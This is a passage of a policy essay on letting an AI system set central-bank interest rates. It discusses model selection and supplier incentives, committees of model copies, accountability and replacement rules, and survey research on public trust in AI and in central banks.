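| Override | Ministers impose a policy in public | The same, while the system keeps publishing the rate it would have set |

Choosing an AI model would give a government much more influence over interest rates than appointing a central banker does. A president can only guess how a nominee will vote, but a government could give five models the same economic data and compare the rates they recommend. If they recommended 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 percent, a government that wanted cheap borrowing before an election could buy the model that recommended 3 percent. The legislature could prevent this by having an independent body choose the model, using tests that it published before any supplier submitted one.

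A long term of office makes little sense for a model that a better one may surpass within a year. The protection would instead have to cover the model's objective and how it is selected. Even then, a government could nearly always claim to be replacing the model because a newer one was better.

Roberts's question about congenial replacements would be easier to answer for an AI system than for Cook, because auditors could run the old and new systems on the same past data. If the new system forecast inflation no better but set rates half a percentage point lower on average, the claim that it was better would look like a pretext.

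Reputation would matter only to the supplier. Pagliuca's finding about reappointment is a warning, because a company that hopes to keep this contract, and perhaps sells the government other software, has a reason to please ministers. The central bank could reduce the risk by running the model on its own computers and keeping a copy the supplier cannot alter.

### A committee of copies

A committee is supposed to bring together people who see the economy differently. Staggered terms help because different U.S. presidents appoint the members, and no U.S. president appoints the regional bank presidents. When two of the Fed's twelve voters dissented in October 2026, the public learned that experienced officials considered inflation the greater danger.

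If twelve copies of one model voted ten to two, the public would learn mainly that the model's answers vary by chance, and all twelve would probably share the model's mistakes. Giving the copies different biographies, like those in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Fed, would produce different positions, but whoever wrote the biographies would control the balance of opinion.

Models from several companies would disagree for better reasons, though they may share many errors because developers train them on much of the same text. The agency could also replace one model at a time, so that no government changed them all at once. A committee of people and AI systems would offer more variety still, provided the human members did their own analysis before seeing the systems' recommendations.

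### Who answers when it errs?

Suppose an AI system mistakes a brief fall in energy prices for a lasting one and cuts the interest rate from 4 to 2 percent. Inflation then reaches 6 percent. The developer says the system passed every test in the contract, the agency that bought it says it followed procurement rules, and the minister says the law forbade him to interfere. All three may be telling the truth, and nobody has been held accountable for the inflation.

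Hamilton warned that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a passage that Roberts quoted in *Slaughter*. The remedy is to assign the responsibilities before anything goes wrong:

- The developer answers for defects that it hid or should have found, and for changes it made without telling the agency.
- The agency answers to the public for choosing, testing and supervising the system, and for every decision the system makes.
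- The minister and the legislature answer for the objective, and for having delegated the decision at all.

Financial liability can provide only limited accountability. One percent of a year's American output is about $300 billion, so no AI developer could compensate the country for a serious recession. Liability can still make a developer more careful, but the consequences that voters care about would have to fall on officials.

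One official should therefore have to appear before legislators and risk losing her job. This is fair only if she can stop the AI system, because otherwise she would take the blame for decisions she did not control. But if she can be dismissed for wrongly stopping it and not for wrongly letting it continue, she will be inclined to let it continue. Legislators would have to judge both choices by what she knew at the time.

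### Does easy replacement help or hurt?

Roberts's reasoning in *Slaughter* suggests that an AI system could be more accountable than any central banker. Cook's term runs until 2038, and the president has failed for more than a year to remove her. A government could replace a failing AI system within days, without proving misconduct or ending anyone's career. Voters who disliked the results could blame the government, which could not shift the blame to a protected official.

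The argument against making an AI system easy to replace is that easy replacement, like easy retraining, would bring back the inflation bias. The system would be accountable to ministers in the same way as their own staff, so making it independent would serve no purpose.

This second argument is the stronger one for interest rates, but it needs adjusting for an AI system. Roberts's concern in *Cook* was that governors who feared dismissal would vote differently. A threat would not sway a system that does not care about being replaced, so a government would have to replace it to change its decisions. A replacement is a single event that a law can require the government to publish, unlike private pressure on a governor. An AI system might therefore be easier to insulate in this respect, as long as its supplier could also resist threats.

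The two cases also conflict less if the power to remove a system is separate from the power to choose its successor. Trump would benefit from removing Cook because he could nominate her replacement. Suppose ministers could suspend an AI system at once for a suspected fault, but a human committee they did not control set the rate until an independent body had approved a repair or a replacement. Ministers could still act on a real safety concern, but they would gain nothing by suspending the system just to get lower rates, because the committee would have no reason to provide them.

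## Would the public accept an AI system in this role?

No elected government could leave interest rates to an AI system for long if most voters objected. Pollsters seldom ask about AI in monetary policy, but one group of political scientists has done so directly.

### Preferring a machine to the other party

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether they would support letting AI set the Fed's base interest rate. Jerome Powell was then the Fed's chair, appointed by Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by Biden, a Democrat, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Support for AI was higher among people told that the other party's president had appointed Powell than among those told that their own party's president had.

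The researchers had expected this. They argued that people in a polarised country want an official from their own side, but would rather have an apparently neutral machine than an official from the other side.

The information could affect only people who did not already see Powell that way, so the researchers estimated the effect on those whose view of his allegiance changed. For example, if average support differed by 10 points between the two groups, but the information changed only a quarter of people's minds about Powell, the effect on that quarter would be 40 points.

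The researchers put the actual increase at over 45 percent, probably of a standard deviation and not 45 percentage points. Conference versions give 35 percent of a standard deviation (DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern, in *Ad Machina*) and 60 percent, with a margin of error from 27 to 94 (DiGiuseppe, in *Ad Machina*). If answers followed a bell curve, the smaller figure would move a typical person from the middle to above 64 percent of the others, and the larger one to above 73 percent. Even shifts this large could leave most people opposed.

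General polls from 2026 suggest that support would start low. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 26 percent viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively (Angelo, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, 2026). Later in March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, and 15 percent said yes (ARY News, *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll*, 2026).

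An Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens at the start of June found that three-quarters thought AI could not make ethical decisions, although a majority expected it to open up new possibilities and relieve suffering (Weimer, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, 2026). People who agree with Stiglitz that the choice between inflation and jobs involves values would probably have the same doubt about an AI system setting interest rates, but people who see the task as technical might not.

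### More trust, less control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people in Britain react to AI in three kinds of government work: processing taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of granting bail. They recruited an online sample that resembled the population in sex, age and politics, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each person read one description for each kind of work. Some descriptions had officials doing the job as they do now, some had AI doing it faster and better, and some listed the same benefits of AI and added a paragraph about one risk.

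| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but the government comes to depend on AI | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody can see how AI decides | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Efficiency made people trust the government more, but they also felt they were losing control over its decisions. Once they read about a risk, they trusted the government less than they did under human officials, and between 66 and 71 percent wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI and people turn against it as they learn what that involves.

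The comparison was harder on AI than on officials because participants read no paragraph about how officials can be slow to explain themselves or difficult to challenge. Part of the drop may therefore be a reaction to hearing any criticism at all. The descriptions also covered administrative work, whereas an interest rate applies to everyone and already cannot be appealed.

Voters also have no direct control over interest rates, so delegating them to an AI would not take any away. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let people hand decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they delegated more to the AI. The researchers suggest that people who avoid algorithms may mainly want to decide for themselves. If so, the reluctance that Wuttke and colleagues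 found may be somewhat weaker for monetary policy, where the choice is between central bankers and an AI, and voters direct neither.

### Working for an algorithm

People might come to accept AI in government by getting used to it elsewhere. To test this, researchers hired American workers through an online marketplace in 2023. They told each worker that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided whether they were suited to a better-paid task. In fact, the researchers assigned the decisions at random and gave everyone the same work. Several days later, under a different employer's name, they asked the workers about using algorithms to decide matters such as parole, food stamps and the location of police patrols. More than 1,500 workers completed all the stages.

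Having an algorithm as boss made no measurable difference to these opinions, whether or not it had given the worker the better job. But workers whose jobs were assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort.

The comments the workers read had more influence. They rated experts' comments about either AI or fashion. Workers who read mostly favourable comments about AI became 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Mostly unfavourable comments made workers 8 points less likely to support this. Favourable comments also made sceptics more supportive. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions, where support was lowest to begin with, barely changed.

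Only 15 percent of these workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ in their views of AI in government. Opinions may be firmer and more partisan now. But if a few comments could change people's minds, acceptance of an AI central banker would depend heavily on who argued for and against it.

### Would officials escape the blame?

Some ethicists worry that officials will follow algorithms to protect themselves, expecting people to blame the algorithm if its advice turns out badly but to blame the official for rejecting good advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* with 2,765 Americans in two samples. In their story, a judge releases a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. The researchers varied whether the judge decided alone or took advice from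 an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and whether the judge followed that advice.

People blamed the judge about 9 percent more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 percent more for rejecting its advice. They also blamed the algorithm, but that did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. The differences were small and disappeared in a third sample, so the safest conclusion is that following an algorithm does not deflect blame. There was some evidence that people blamed the judge more when they thought the judge had let the algorithm make the decision.

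This should worry a committee that routinely adopts an AI system's recommended interest rate, since voters may think the committee has neglected its job. The finding applies less to a system that sets the rate itself, because the judge always made the final decision. If the system set the rate, a minister could say, as Australian politicians do about the Reserve Bank, that the decision was not his. Nobody has tested whether voters would accept this excuse for an AI system's decision.

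### What trust in central banks rests on

An AI system would take over from institutions whose own public support is uneven. *Trust in Central Banks* (Ehrmann, 2024), a review by an ECB economist, explains why that support matters. In a study of Dutch consumers, those who trusted the ECB more tended to expect inflation closer to its target. Trust also discourages politicians from interfering. In 1974 Helmut Schmidt, then the German chancellor, warned his party's leaders against a public fight with the Bundesbank because public opinion "would not stand on our side".

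Even if an AI system's policy was exactly right, it would face the dilemma of the inflation-bias model if people did not trust it to keep inflation low. It would have to either allow the inflation they expected or cause a recession.

Central banks can lose support quickly. Ehrmann measures net satisfaction with the Bank of England as the share of people satisfied with how it sets interest rates minus the share dissatisfied. It was 40 to 50 percent in the early 2000s, later fell to single digits, recovered to between 20 and 30 percent, and then fell to −20 percent in the third quarter of 2023, after the surge in inflation. Net trust in the ECB was 20 to 30 percent in its first decade, fell to about −20 percent after the financial and debt crises, and has never fully recovered.

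Trust in the ECB from 1999 to 2010 depended on growth, unemployment and government debt, and once researchers allowed for these, missing the inflation target had no detectable effect. But inflation was fairly stable in those years, and later work suggests that it affects trust only after it rises enough for people to worry about it. During the recent surge in inflation, trust in the ECB fell in some surveys but hardly moved in the main European one.

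Many people know too little about central banks to judge them separately from other institutions. Most respondents in a Dutch survey thought the government was responsible for price stability. In the main European survey, more than half of respondents give the same answer about their trust in the EU, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the ECB. People also report more trust in the ECB when asked early in a survey than after they have had a chance to think about what it does.

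That resembles the fall in trust among the British respondents who learned about the risks of AI, but learning does not always reduce trust. Studies in several countries find that people who know more about central banks trust them more. In one experiment, consumers who learned the ECB's inflation target became more confident that it would keep prices stable, but the effect soon faded. When researchers also explained the reasons for the target, the effect was larger and lasted longer, and it reached people with little financial knowledge. A government could explain an AI system's target in the same way, but it would be much harder to explain how the system chose a particular month's interest rate.

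In the United States, trust in the Federal Reserve also follows party lines. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, found that people who shared the president's party trusted the Fed most in every year from 2001 to 2023. The pattern broke in 2025, when Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did after a Republican president took office.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

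People accept an institution if they approve of it or at least put up with it. An institution is legitimate if it has a right to make its decisions. Tucker and van 't Klooster, in different ways, tie that right to the reasons for delegating, not to the institution's current popularity. *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes acceptance and perceived legitimacy as fundamental to democracy. But perceived legitimacy, like acceptance, is an attitude, and people can be mistaken about who deserves power.

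Public acceptance and legitimacy do not always go together. In late 2023, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with how the Bank of England set interest rates, but the Bank still had the right to set them because Parliament had given it the task and could take it back. The public can also accept an institution that lacks legitimacy. If most people believe that the government controls inflation, they may put up with an independent central bank only because they do not realise how much power it has.

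People may also go along with an AI system because they like its answers. In an experiment on contested moral issues, participants were more willing to act on an AI system's verdict when it matched their beliefs, but they did not trust the system more or think it fairer. An AI central banker that cut rates might be popular for the same reason. YouGov (2026) found that in January 2026, 48 percent of Americans wanted lower rates, 18 percent wanted no change and 3 percent wanted higher rates. The Fed raised its rate that September. A central bank has to be able to make decisions that hardly anyone wants, and people who support an AI system only when they agree with its decisions would stop supporting it when it made one.

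Support that comes from disliking the current chair has a similar weakness. Suppose that 40 percent of people would choose AI over a chair from the other party, but only 20 percent would choose it over a chair from their own. In an evenly divided country, 30 percent support AI at any time. When a chair from the other party takes over, the total stays the same, but many supporters turn against AI and former opponents replace them. A party is also most likely to be able to pass the necessary law when it holds the presidency and expects to choose the next chair, which is when its voters have the least reason to want an AI.

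The best argument that the public would accept an AI system is that both parties may distrust the Fed. *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve* (Kuang, Weber and Xie, 2024) surveyed 5,205 American consumers. CFO Dive reported that 66 percent of those who leaned Democratic thought the Fed favoured Republicans, while 60 percent of those who leaned Republican thought it favoured Democrats. If each party suspects the Fed of favouring the other, both may welcome a neutral AI system, and that compromise could last longer than either party's enthusiasm for it.

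Public acceptance would last only while both sides believed that the AI system was neutral, and that belief is easy to damage. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive if participants had first read a short message that it was biased against their party. A politician who disliked the interest rates an AI system set could send the same message to millions of people.

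Voters who wanted AI because they disliked Powell might also be disappointed by its decisions. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee chose rates that differed from the Fed's by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. If a real system behaved similarly, these voters would get almost the same interest rates and could no longer blame them on a chair from the other party.
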